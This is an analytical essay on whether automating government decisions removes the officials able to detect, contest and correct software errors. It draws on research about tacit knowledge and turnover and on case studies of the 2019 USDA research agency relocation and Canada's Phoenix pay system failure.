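# Does automating public administration remove the people who would notice AI failures?

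## The question, and why officials might notice what software misses

Governments use software to help decide who qualifies for a benefit, how much a public employee is paid each month, and which claims to investigate. In many programmes officials used to make these decisions, and in some programmes software now makes them alone. Critics worry that an agency that replaces its officials' judgment may also lose the people who could tell when the software is wrong.

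Suppose a caseworker, an official who decides or prepares decisions on individual cases, checks a letter before it goes out. The letter orders a school kitchen assistant to repay eleven months of housing benefit because her earnings doubled in August. Nothing in it breaks a rule, but the caseworker has handled many kitchen assistants' files and knows that their pay does not double in August, when the schools are shut. She suspects late back pay, or another person's wages in the wrong file, and holds the letter. In an automated decision, software issues the letter without an official deciding the case, and the first person to doubt it may be the kitchen assistant.

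Fixing such an error takes three abilities, which an agency can lose separately. Detection means someone recognises that a system's outputs are wrong. Contestation means someone inside or outside the agency formally objects and the agency must answer. Correction means the agency stops the error, fixes its cause and repairs the decisions it has already made. For example, a caseworker may spot the mistake when nobody is obliged to listen, or a claimant may win her appeal while the same faulty letter goes to thousands of others.

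Some governments now plan staff cuts that rely on AI. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) describes a Dutch plan to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15%, saving €3.5 billion a year from 2035. The article also reports that experts think many public tasks are still hard to automate.

### What experienced officials know

The caseworker could explain her doubt about August if somebody asked, but she could not have listed in advance much of what makes her pause over a file. This is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down and often cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. He wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." For example, a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how.

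Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the whole face while relying on many details, most of which she could not name. Medical diagnosis works the same way. A textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but students cannot use the list until a teacher has trained them to apply it to patients, and their skill keeps growing with practice.

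He was writing about science and perception, so applying his point to a benefits office is an inference, though a fairly natural one. He also accepted that observers can often work out afterwards what a skilled person was relying on, though he thought such studies were always incomplete. So a programmer could interview the caseworker and add a rule that flags any August pay rise for school staff. But the interview would help much less with errors the caseworker has not yet seen.

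Tacit knowledge belongs to people, while institutional memory is what an organisation can recall and use of its past decisions, exceptions and mistakes, through both its people and its records. A memo may record that an employer always reports wages late, but somebody has to know that the memo exists. Staff turnover can reduce this memory even when no software is involved. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) warn in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that AI "efficiencies" may weaken public bodies unless enough employees remain to absorb crises and turnover while preserving institutional knowledge.

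### Three kinds of software

How hard an error is to spot depends partly on the system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types, but three broader groups are enough here.

A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote. Florida, Texas and California have run rule-based benefits platforms, and their failures typically came from rules that were coded incorrectly. An expert can in principle find the fault by reading the code, although thousands of intersecting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow.

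A risk-scoring model learns patterns from past cases and ranks new ones by how likely they seem to involve error or fraud. Child protection services use similar models, such as one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families from 1 to 20 for the danger of abuse or neglect. Auditors can inspect the weights in a simple model like that one, but with more complex models they can only test how the scores behave. A score is also harder to doubt than a letter, because a single file rarely shows whether a 14 should have been a 9.

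A language-model agent builds on a general-purpose text model and can take a series of actions, such as looking up records and filing forms. It can produce a fluent explanation that does not reflect the real basis of its output. Rystrøm and colleagues describe agentic systems as "still in their infancy". They give as an early example Bürokratt, an Estonian government chatbot that its developers are extending to query data across the state. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), which draws on interviews with civil servants, finds that overseeing agents intensifies public bodies' existing governance problems.

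Most of the evidence from real programmes therefore concerns rule-based systems and risk-scoring models, and applying it to agents takes some care. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 prominent papers on AI in government and found that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system under study could support.

### The argument in five steps

The claim that automation removes the people who would notice its failures is a chain of five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

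1. Officials learn what a correct decision looks like by deciding cases. This is Polanyi's account of diagnosis moved into an office. It would be in trouble if new recruits with a good manual caught planted errors as often as colleagues with twenty years of files behind them.

2. Automation takes away that work, and then the posts. Officials who only watch the software may suffer deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Managers looking for savings may then ask what the watchers are for. None of this has to happen. An agency can give routine files to software and keep its caseworkers on the hard ones. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, a review of state and local administration in the United States, found that many jobs were getting more complicated and were not disappearing. Agencies also lose staff for reasons unrelated to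 software, so it matters who left, when, and whether a budget cut would have removed them anyway.

3. Nobody left inside the agency can tell a wrong output from a right one. A small surviving team that kept catching errors would refute this, and might be all that an agency needs. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) makes the point that safe delegation does not require universal expertise: some people must be able to build the systems, others to interpret them, those affected to challenge them, and institutions to revise them. Evidence could also come from the opposite direction. If experienced officials looked at wrong outputs and passed them, their later departure cost the agency little detection. If they saw the errors and managers overruled them, the missing ability was contestation, and more experts would not have supplied it.

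4. Errors last longer and reach more people. The reach comes largely from the software itself, since one faulty rule applies to every file whoever is on the payroll. Losing staff should mainly affect how long the error survives. If comparable errors lasted just as long in agencies that had kept their caseworkers, this step would fail.

5. Rebuilding the skill is slow, so the delegation becomes hard to reverse. If people learn by deciding cases, an agency that no longer decides any has nowhere to train their successors. A counterexample would be an agency that returned to sound manual decisions within a few months, perhaps by calling back retired staff.

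Indiana is an example of the middle of this chain. Shorey, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, describes how the state stopped having career caseworkers interview applicants for food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and used self-service forms and newly hired call-centre workers instead. The new workers lacked the experience to judge complex calls, and millions of pages of documents overwhelmed them. Denials rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left.

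This fits the argument quite well, with two reservations. First, the state changed the staff, the paperwork and the burden on applicants all at once, so the problems cannot be attributed to the loss of experience alone, and a rise in denials does not by itself show how many were wrong. Second, someone inside must still have been able to tell a good decision from a bad one, because corrections were made.

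### How success breeds dependency

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that a government can become more dependent on software even while the software performs well. They use principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) hands work to another (the agent) that it cannot fully watch. The theory usually deals with agents who pursue their own interests. Software has no interests, but they argue that the control problem remains. Officials may be unable to assess how the system reaches its outputs, and citizens may have no clear way to contest them. The government also comes to depend on the system as its own expertise erodes.

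The dependency builds up gradually. A system does well, so the government extends it and cuts staff who no longer seem necessary. Each good year makes the next cut look safer. When performance falters, or the public wants something different, the people who could have taken the work back have gone. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success". Dependency also weakens the government's bargaining position with its supplier. A provider can go bankrupt or lose interest in the product, as Schmitz and Bryson point out, and a system that a state cannot do without could be used to blackmail it.

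The experiment in the same paper tests something narrower. In it, 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions, some with human officials and some with AI. Reading about efficient AI raised trust in government by half a point but strengthened the feeling of losing control. When the descriptions had human officials, 45.4% of respondents felt a lack of control, compared with 81.6% when they had AI and a warning about dependency. These are reactions to being told about a risk. Only agencies' own histories can show whether they really lose the capacity to take work back.

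### The case against relying on officials

The discretion that lets a caseworker hold back a wrong letter also lets her delay a payment the applicant is owed. She may dislike the applicant, be tired, or read a vague rule more harshly than a colleague would. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that this is a reason to take the decision away from her.

Sparks and Jayaram start from the neo-republican account of freedom, taken mainly from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this view a person is unfree when someone else can interfere with her choices at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Law reduces such domination because it binds officials, but somebody has to apply the law, and where it is vague the official's own will decides how. Pettit finds discretion acceptable under certain conditions, including that citizens can contest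 decisions, have reason to trust the officials and share equal influence over the laws. Sparks and Jayaram object that a police officer who may search people on "reasonable suspicion" has power over them even if citizens adopted that standard democratically. Software has no will of its own. It can apply the same criteria to everyone, and a claimant gains nothing by flattering it.

One objection is that software carries out the will of whoever designed it. Sparks and Jayaram answer that criteria set in advance are still better than case-by-case judgment, because people can learn the rules and plan around them. They argue that automation can fully reduce domination only if elected representatives or their delegates introduce the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it weighs only factors that everyone can accept.

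This is a serious case, and evidence that officials are good at spotting errors would not refute it. Sparks and Jayaram separate the question of whether discretion produces better decisions from whether it leaves people under another's power, and the same caseworker's discretion may do both. Their argument runs into difficulty when it requires that citizens be able to contest decisions, because whoever hears an objection must be able to tell whether it is right. They allow that another automated system might hear the appeal, but this helps only if that system does not have the same fault as the first. They also have a doubt about their own case, because automation makes it harder to find anyone to blame, and being able to blame those who rule us may be part of living in a democratic community.

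Others expect AI to improve scrutiny. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could make agencies' first decisions more accurate, make review easier to use and help legislators see which agency choices deserve their attention. If so, the ability to detect errors might move outside the agency rather than disappear.

### Officials who might refuse

In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) distinguish the harm AI systems do by failing from the harm they do by working "too well", and argue that the two need different remedies. The second kind of harm is an old worry about bureaucracy. The sociologist Max Weber thought that impersonal rules brought equal treatment and efficiency but left less room for individual autonomy.

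Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, raise a similar worry about the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. They write that the number and continuity of civil servants act as "ballast". A president's order often has no real effect until it changes what public servants do, and they have some discretion. If AI replaced them, an executive could turn a welfare programme against one group by changing a single prompt.

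Schneier and Sanders write about resistance to change in general. A more specific version of the argument is that officials, unlike software, can refuse or delay an unlawful order. Schmitz and Bryson lend this some support by tracing whistle-blowing and the questioning of instructions to the variety of moral outlooks among officials, which widespread use of AI could reduce. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that this need keeps states at least somewhat tied to human interests.

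This argument is separate from the five steps because it applies even if the outputs are exactly what the agency's leaders want. The agency loses officials who can contest orders from within. A language-model agent might decline an instruction, but the executive who gave it could switch to another model. Resistance from officials also slows the lawful orders of an elected government, and Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could in theory help new leaders carry out what voters asked for. The record of unlawful welfare programmes offers some evidence of how often officials actually use their power to refuse.

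## What a reorganisation without automation shows: two US farm research agencies, 2019

Indiana lost experienced caseworkers while it was introducing new forms and a new call centre, so the effect of losing them is hard to isolate. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) offers a simpler case. In 2019 it moved most posts at two of its research agencies from Washington to Kansas City, and a large part of the staff left rather than move. No software took over their work, so automation cannot explain what happened afterwards.

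The Economic Research Service (ERS) employs mostly economists, who publish forecasts, data and research on subjects such as farm income and food prices. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards about $2 billion a year in grants to universities and other bodies. Neither agency decides benefit claims, so their staff are only loosely comparable to caseworkers. But an economist who senses that a farm-income figure is wrong relies on the same kind of tacit knowledge as a caseworker. She may also be the only person likely to doubt the figure, because members of the public can't check a forecast against their own records as a benefit claimant can check her stated earnings.

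### How the agencies lost their staff

Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue announced in August 2018 that the agencies would leave Washington, and in June 2019 he named Kansas City as their new location. The department planned to relocate 253 of 329 positions at ERS and 294 of 315 at NIFA, according to *Agency Relocations* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Staff had until 30 September, about four months, to move or leave. An estimated 121 permanent full-time staff left ERS in fiscal 2019, the budget year that ended on that date, and 157 left NIFA, up from 34 and 29 the year before. Counts of the loss vary, and an ERS official later said the agency had lost about 75% of its personnel.

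The agencies could not quickly replace many of the people who left. In October 2018, NIFA had 24 grants managers with at least ten years of federal service. By February 2020 it had 4, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *USDA Research Integrity and Capacity* (2020). NIFA also lost seven of its eight budget staff. HuffPost's *How Will Trump Sabotage Government?* describes staff who had children about to start high school, had spouses with jobs in Washington, or were close to retirement. Laura Dodson, an ERS economist and union official, told HuffPost that people left too abruptly to train successors.

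Before it chose a site, the department estimated in briefing documents that 65% to 75% of ERS employees would leave. Officials forecast that the move would save taxpayers more than $300 million over 15 years, but GAO's *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022) found that they had left out the costs of attrition and disruption. Mick Mulvaney, then President Trump's budget director and acting chief of staff, welcomed the departures and called the move "a wonderful way to streamline government", according to HuffPost.

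### Output came back and experience did not

GAO compared the agencies before and after the move, using personnel records for fiscal 2015 to 2021, counts of ERS publications, and the dates when NIFA received and funded grant proposals. It had no comparison agency that stayed in Washington, and the Covid pandemic reached the United States within six months of the deadline. The timing suggests that the move contributed to the changes, but GAO could not measure how much of them it caused.

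| Permanent full-time staff at the end of the fiscal year | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERS, all | 273 | 193 | 246 |
| ERS, more than two years' service there | 229 | 88 | 83 |
| NIFA, all | 288 | 183 | 246 |
| NIFA, more than two years' service there | 236 | 56 | 51 |

Output fell at first. ERS published 20 of its most detailed research reports in fiscal 2018, 12 in 2019, and 3 in the first eight months of fiscal 2020. The number of outlook reports on commodity markets held steady because the law requires them and officials prioritised them. At NIFA, the median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. The agency also pays grants to universities under fixed formulas, and by the end of March 2020 it had made no payments on that year's awards. It borrowed five budget staff from a sister agency, and by the end of May it had made payments on nearly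 all of them.

By the end of fiscal 2021, output had largely recovered. ERS was publishing about as many research reports as in the years before the move, and NIFA handled the next round of competitive proposals faster than any of the previous five. Headcount was not far below its old level, and ERS had 168 economists, three more than in 2018. But the workforce was much less experienced, with 66% of ERS staff and 79% of NIFA staff having worked there for two years or less, compared with 16% and 18% before the move.

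This makes 2021 the most useful year for the argument, because the agencies had regained most of their staff but little of their experience. The volume of work did not stay low, as it should have if it had depended mainly on long service. On these measures the agencies rebuilt within two years, which counts somewhat against the fifth step of the argument, that lost skill is slow to replace.

Part of the slowdown at NIFA came before most of the departures. By the following March, the agency had funded 94% of its competitive grants for fiscal 2015, 65% for 2018 and 53% for 2019. The pandemic also helped the recovery, because it led the department to allow remote work, which officials said made recruiting easier. Years of service at one agency are a crude measure of skill, since a newly hired economist may have a doctorate and fifteen years' experience elsewhere.

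A count of reports also doesn't measure how difficult they were to write. James MacDonald, a former ERS branch chief who retired because of the move and then returned part-time, told HuffPost that the agency was producing fewer big, difficult reports and many short, simple ones. For example, he said, a team that had studied antibiotic use in livestock no longer existed. Farmers were using fewer antibiotics, he said, but ERS no longer had a good grasp of what was happening. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) is more favourable, noting that ERS published 78 reports in fiscal 2023, more than before the move, and ranked third in the world among institutions for agricultural economics. Both accounts could be true, because an agency can publish more reports and still have lost some of its hardest specialities.

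The larger problem for the question of who notices errors is that GAO measured how much the agencies produced and how quickly, but not how often forecasts were wrong for avoidable reasons or how often colleagues caught mistakes before publication. ERS could have become much worse at spotting errors without these figures changing. A quality-control sample, in which skilled reviewers redo a random set of finished work, might have detected a decline, but GAO had no such data.

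### The checks that stopped

In fiscal 2014, ERS set up a Data Product Review Council, a panel of its own staff who checked a few of the agency's published data products at a time against federal standards, including objectivity and transparency. USDA Office of Inspector General's *Economic Research Service’s Data Product Review Council Review Process* (2022) found that the council completed no reviews between July 2019 and the winter of 2021–22. An ERS official told the inspectors that the agency lacked the staff. Other tasks came first because the reviews took place after publication.

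ERS put nothing in their place. The official said that ordinary peer review had kept standards up, but could not produce documents showing that peer reviewers had checked the data against the federal standards. The agency's website did not mention the pause.

This is the most direct evidence on detection in the case, and it points to something the five steps leave out. The remaining economists may have been able to recognise a bad data product, but they stopped looking because managers who were short of people chose to keep publishing and give up the reviews. That choice was reasonable, since a missing outlook report would have been obvious within weeks, while few outsiders would notice a missing review. An agency that cuts staff after automating could be tempted to do the same, even if it keeps some experts.

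ERS went without the safeguard of council reviews for more than two years, but nobody has established whether errors got through as a result. The inspectors reported no wrong figures, but they were examining the review process and did not test the data. The safeguard was also limited, since the council had covered only five data products in its last round before the pause and its standards concerned usefulness and accessibility as well as accuracy.

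Restarting the reviews took only a few experienced people. The USDA Economic Research Service's *ERS Data Product Quality Reviews* lists the members of each council. The 2019 and 2021–22 councils had eight members each, and only two people, Mark Denbaly and Katherine Ralston, served on both. One of the two chaired every round until the end of 2023, and the reviews continued until at least summer 2025. This fits the idea that a small surviving team can be enough, though the list doesn't show whether the new council was as good at finding faults as the old one. Dealing with the products released during the pause took longer, and ERS gave itself until September 2023 to decide how to check them.

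The agency also lost some of its understanding of its own methods. Dodson told HuffPost that she had to learn a decades-old statistical program, and that she and her colleagues went through code left by their predecessors to try to work out how they had done the work. The people who could explain the code had gone. Someone who is still learning what a program does will probably struggle to notice when it goes wrong.

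### Research on forgetting and turnover

Organisational researchers have studied this kind of loss, though often through argument or case studies. In *Remembrance of Things Past?*, Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips (2004) studied hotels in Cuba that had formed alliances with foreign companies. They distinguished accidental from deliberate forgetting, and the loss of established knowledge from the loss of knowledge an organisation has only just gained. Deliberate forgetting can be useful, for example to break a bad habit. The loss Dodson describes was of established knowledge, and it was accidental because nobody at ERS had decided that the agency could do without that knowledge.

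Susan Fisher and Margaret White (2000) argue in *Downsizing in a Learning Organization* that such losses can be larger than the fall in headcount. Their paper is theoretical and reports no new data. They reason that organisations learn through networks of people, so each departure also removes that person's connections. For instance, ten colleagues who all consult one another form 45 pairs. If five leave, half the people remain but only 10 pairs, or 22%. In real networks, people consult some colleagues more than others, so an agency's loss may depend heavily on who leaves.

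In his essay *Institutional Amnesia* (2000), Christopher Pollitt argues that public bodies were getting worse at remembering their past even as computers made information easier to store. He blamed frequent restructuring and faster staff turnover, among other things. In *Institutional Amnesia and Public Policy* (2019), Alastair Stark and Brian Head set out a framework for analysing the problem and note that few policy scholars had examined it in depth. Pollitt's explanation fits ERS well, but his essay does not show how much memory an agency can lose before its work suffers.

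Quantitative studies of turnover come closer to an answer, and their findings are less alarming. In *Employee Turnover and Organizational Performance*, Kenneth Meier and Alisa Hicklin (2008) used nine years of data on several hundred Texas school districts. Districts with higher teacher turnover did worse on their main goal, getting pupils through state exams. On a harder secondary goal, preparing pupils for university, districts with moderate turnover did better than those with very little or a great deal. This may be because newcomers bring ideas that a settled staff lacks.

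*Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw, 2013) pooled 300 correlations from earlier studies. The average correlation between turnover and performance was −0.15, so turnover accounted for about 2% of the differences in performance. The correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.17, when organisations were cutting jobs, and close to zero when they dismissed individual employees. These correlations don't show that turnover lowers performance, because staff may also leave an organisation that is already failing.

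So losing staff does not always damage an agency. But ERS's losses went well beyond moderate turnover, with 44% of its permanent staff leaving in fiscal 2019, up from about one in nine in fiscal 2018. The quantitative studies also measure results such as exam passes and business performance, not the mistakes that staff caught or missed.

### Objections, and a second move

Many people foresaw the loss and objected. More than a thousand scientists and economists signed a letter against the relocation, and staff at both agencies voted to form unions. According to GAO, the department's leaders told managers not to collect employees' views during planning for the move. The relocation went ahead despite the objections. GAO later made eight recommendations, including that the department write down its plans for replacing key staff. In March 2025 GAO still listed all eight as open.

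By then the department was shrinking again. The Federation of American Scientists' *Safeguarding Agricultural Research and Development Capacity* reports that more than 15,000 employees, about 15% of the workforce, left in the first months of the second Trump administration. ERS, which had only recently recovered, lost an estimated 26% of its staff in 2025, according to the American Statistical Association.

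In July 2025 the department announced a much larger relocation. Douglas (2026), in *US farm agency staff warn trade, research, aid programs at risk*, reports that it intends to move over half of its 4,600 staff in and around Washington to offices in other regions. Clayton (2026), in *Move or Leave*, reports that many of them learned they had only weeks to decide. Heckman and Newhouse (2026), in *USDA hasn’t looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations*, found in August that the department had not studied how many people would leave, although, according to its internal data, it was preparing for heavy turnover. In November 2026 GAO's *Department of Agriculture* found that the department had disclosed little about whether officials had analysed key issues before deciding. The department almost certainly knew how many staff had left after the earlier relocation, since GAO had published the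 figures nearly four years earlier.

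## Canada's Phoenix pay system: the pay experts left before the software worked

Canada's federal government moved its payroll jobs and replaced the payroll software, whereas the US Department of Agriculture moved its researchers' jobs to another city without changing their software. From 2012, Canada closed the pay offices of 46 departments and agencies and moved their work to a new Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. In 2016, it replaced its 40-year-old pay software with Phoenix, a rule-based system that IBM had adapted from a commercial product. By then, most of the experienced pay staff in those 46 organisations had left. On 19 April 2017, about half of all federal employees received a paycheque with an error.

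### What pay advisors did by hand

Pay advisors, also called compensation advisors, were the caseworkers of this system. The government had about 2,000 of them before the change, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). They entered changes to people's pay, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. They had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules because the government had over 105 collective agreements, as well as other contracts.

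Some government employees receive an isolated post allowance for working in a remote place. When one of them fills in for a supervisor on leave, she earns a higher rate known as acting pay. She may still be entitled to the allowance in her temporary job, but somebody has to check this and restart the payment by hand. The Interdepartmental Analysis Working Group's 2017 report, *Root Cause Analysis on Phoenix Issues*, explains why this so often went wrong. Phoenix opens a new record for the temporary job but leaves the allowance attached to the old one, and it does not prompt an advisor to act. If the paperwork arrives late, Phoenix also takes back the allowance it has already paid for the weeks she was acting. The group found that this caused severe hardship, and had heard of employees turning down acting jobs for fear of losing pay.

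An advisor who knew the remote offices would probably have looked for the allowance when such a request came in. Programmers can capture some of this tacit knowledge afterwards, and the working group proposed a search that would list everyone whose allowance might need restarting. But it did so more than a year after the launch, when the gap had already cost people money.

Many witnesses thought the government had not understood what pay advisors did from day to day, according to the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance's report *The Phoenix Pay Problem* (2018).

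### Cutting the staff and the software

The government expected to save about C$70 million a year starting in 2016–17, mostly by employing fewer advisors. By early 2016 it had abolished about 1,200 advisor posts in the 46 organisations and created 460 at Miramichi, a net loss of about 740. The other 55 departments and agencies kept about 800 advisors of their own.

The government chose Miramichi partly for political reasons. It had promised to replace jobs lost when a firearms centre closed, according to *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a study it commissioned from the consulting firm Goss Gilroy Inc. in 2017. Jean Goulet of the Auditor General's office told the senators that very few of the advisors who received notice agreed to move there, so the centre had to hire many people with little experience.

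The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) provides the best evidence of the harm this did. Before the move, an average advisor handled 184 employees' files. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, expected 200 after the move and 400 once Phoenix was running. In July 2015, advisors at Miramichi could handle only about 150, which the Auditor General attributed largely to a lack of training and experience. They were still using the old software, so Phoenix cannot explain this fall of nearly a fifth. Part of it may have come from the files themselves, which centre staff told the senators were often incomplete when they received them.

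Meanwhile, the executives running the project were cutting back the software. In 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and introduce, against an approved budget of $155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, which employees receive when a change reaches the system after it should have taken effect. In June 2015 they cancelled a trial in one department because Phoenix had major defects and they could not reschedule the trial without delaying the launch. Auditors later checked 111 of the functions that advisors needed and found that 30 were missing at launch. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed testing and had not been retested.

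Many people warned that the project was not ready. In the summer of 2015 IBM proposed delaying the launch by about nine months. Staff at Miramichi said the system would not work, according to a union leader. In February 2016 the consulting firm Gartner advised the government to start with a few departments that had simple pay and to keep the old system running alongside Phoenix. The executives launched Phoenix in 34 departments and agencies later that month and in the other 67 in April.

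The layoffs help explain the hurry. Regan Watts of IBM told the senators that managers wanted everything running by April 2016 because advisors had already received their layoff notices. IBM had an interest in blaming its client, but Carla Qualtrough, the minister responsible for Phoenix in 2018, gave a similar account: "We didn't have people to run the system." If she was right, the change had become hard to reverse before Phoenix had paid anyone. Goulet was less sure, because the old system kept running until April for the second group of departments. He thought the government might have been able to return to it for a while, but his office had not checked.

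### Employees noticed at once

Employees could tell without an expert's help that their pay had not arrived. A union leader told the senators about one employee who came back from five months of disability leave and received nothing for two months, then irregular amounts for the next eight. The department knew even before the launch that Phoenix had critical weaknesses, such as its inability to process retroactive pay.

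So the government did not lose the ability to detect errors in the way the five-step argument predicts. Someone who knows roughly what she should receive will notice when an error takes money from her, whether or not the agency still employs experts. Outsiders had no similar way to check the farm research agencies' figures.

But employees could see only their own errors. The department took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem, and about another year to understand it better. At first it thought that many of the errors came from staff who did not know how and when to enter information. It did not track how many paycheques were wrong, so the Auditor General estimated the number from a sample of employees, much as an agency would for quality control. About 30% of the sampled employees had an error in April 2016, and 51% did a year later. To find the faults in the software,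 the department had to analyse about 200 custom programs, and by June 2017 it had finished six.

Some errors were hard for employees to notice. The Interdepartmental Analysis Working Group found that when an employee's acting pay arrived late and covered more than one calendar year, Phoenix could deduct too much for their pension, and the pension plan could not refund the excess. To catch errors like these, an agency still needs people who know what the deduction should be. Staff also caught some mistakes before they did any harm. Advisors at Miramichi told the senators that they had stopped a paycheque for $3.5 million.

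Departments were supposed to review paycheques before they went out, but they could not always do so because the central department restricted their access to Phoenix and often told them at the last minute when it would be available. Some had to do their checks in the evenings or at weekends. These restrictions would have hindered experienced reviewers too.

### Objections that waited in a queue

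Objections to Phoenix had already failed before the launch. People who saw the danger could object, but nobody independent of the project had to answer them. Only the project's own executives could brief the deputy minister, the department's most senior official, and they left out important problems. The department commissioned an outside review, which concluded that Phoenix was ready, but the reviewers had interviewed only project staff. Staff warnings were similarly ineffective in Australia's Robodebt, a welfare debt scheme.

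After the launch, employees could object by filing a pay request, contacting a call centre or asking their union to bring a grievance. Under their terms of employment, most changes should have appeared in their pay within about 30 days. But requests waited an average of more than three months for an advisor, and by June 2017 about 49,000 people had waited over a year.

| Pay Centre, end of month | Outstanding pay requests | Employees with at least one |
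|---|---|---|
| January 2015, hiring complete | 41,774 | 15,480 |
| January 2016, before Phoenix | 95,589 | 35,912 |
| April 2016, after the second launch | 206,223 | 72,182 |
| June 2017 | 494,534 | 152,517 |

The number of requests more than doubled in the year before Phoenix. Some of the increase came from departments handing over their files, but the Auditor General concluded that centralisation was already causing requests to pile up. Phoenix then made the backlog much worse because it created errors that advisors had to fix by hand, and too few people at the centre knew how.

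More experts would not have solved every problem. Advisors told the auditors that Phoenix often rejected their entries for reasons they did not understand. Entering certain data while the system was calculating pay caused further errors, so the department locked advisors out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days.

### Would Phoenix have failed anyway?

The Auditor General blamed management, calling Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". A proper trial or an independent review might have stopped the launch, regardless of who was working at Miramichi. Poor management explains why the errors began better than the loss of staff does, but it explains less convincingly why they lasted so long. The two causes are also hard to separate, because abolishing the posts before anyone had tested the software was itself a management decision.

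The complexity of the pay rules also mattered. Goss Gilroy concluded that the government underestimated the complexity involved, and that this led to the project's downfall. But the old system had faced complicated rules too, and it relied on advisors to do much of the work by hand, though many employees complained of long delays in 2007. The advisors' experience was valuable largely because the rules were so complex. Even after Phoenix gained a function for late acting pay in 2017, 40% of acting-pay requests still needed some manual work.

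Some of the experts would have left even if the old offices had stayed open. The department warned in 2007 that the pay system relied on staff who were due to retire within a few years. Advisors also moved often between departments, and the government hoped that a single centre would make the workforce more stable. But with ordinary turnover, the people who stay can train the newcomers. The consultancy purposeworks writes in *Sometimes Phoenix Doesn't Rise from the Ashes*, its summary of Goss Gilroy's study, that the government set up no formal way to pass on knowledge before it eliminated the posts.

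The ideal test would compare the 46 organisations that lost their advisors with the 55 that kept them. The auditors could not compare backlogs because they had no figures for the 55, and they did not report error rates separately for the two groups.

The senators heard from Statistics Canada, which had kept its pay advisors in six regional offices, and Correctional Service Canada, which runs the federal prisons and had laid off all of its advisors. At Statistics Canada, 20% of the 7,500 employees had had a pay problem, while more than two-thirds of the prison service's employees had received the wrong pay. Statistics Canada's officials said their advisors' knowledge was one reason the agency did better. However, prison officers work shifts, which Phoenix was not programmed to handle, so the prison service would probably have done worse anyway. Auditors also found that all seven client organisations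 they examined, including two that had kept their advisors, struggled to send Phoenix accurate information on time.

Most plausibly, poor management put a faulty system into service, and the loss of advisors then made its errors much slower to repair. This fits Goss Gilroy's advice that the government keep enough capacity, expertise and "corporate memory" until a new system is fully in place, and not expect savings until well after the launch. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* now summarises one of the study's criticisms as "reduced capacity too early".

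### Rehiring, and a backlog ten years later

By mid-2018 the department had hired almost 1,000 people to deal with the problems. It cut their general training from 18 months to 12 and gave them only four days of training on Phoenix. Staff at Miramichi wanted the longer course back. At their suggestion, the centre began grouping advisors into "pods" that served particular departments and could get to know their pay problems. This restored part of the arrangement the government had abolished. Some staff defended the software, saying it processed routine transactions four times faster.

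According to purposeworks, the Pay Centre's workforce had quadrupled by 2026, and 60% of it was working on the backlog. Unlike the farm research agencies' quicker recovery, this slow recovery supports the fifth step of the argument, that lost skill is hard to rebuild. But the comparison is imperfect, because new errors kept arriving while the centre was training its recruits.

In 2018, the senators put the unplanned cost at about $2.2 billion, equal to 31 years of the expected savings. The Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO, 2019) cited a government estimate of $2.6 billion for stabilising Phoenix and correcting the pay files. purposeworks gives a total of about $5 billion but cites no source.

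The backlog has fallen but not disappeared. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) counted 233,653 overdue transactions on 30 September 2025, down from 410,270 in April 2023. They affected 133,619 employees. Two-thirds were more than a year old, and 7% were more than six years old. Public Services and Procurement Canada's own count for late September was lower, about 186,000, because it leaves out some of the transactions and waiting time that the auditors included. The department's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing in May, put the overdue total at 132,000 on 25 March 2026.

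Errors are also still common. In 2024–25, 29% of employees had at least one mistake in their basic or acting pay, and about two-thirds of the errors that auditors found came from data entry. The department reports that pay is 98.4% accurate, which may be consistent with the 29% figure. If 1.6% of paycheques were wrong at random, about a third of employees paid 26 times a year would have at least one error in that year.

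The department says automation and AI have reduced manual work at the centre, and it plans to use AI to process more cases. Over the 12 reporting periods to March 2026, staff still processed about 1.14 million transactions by hand, while automation handled about 346,000, or 23% of the total. The department's monthly figures do not separate AI from simpler automation. The automated share was slightly lower at the end of the 12 periods than at the start.

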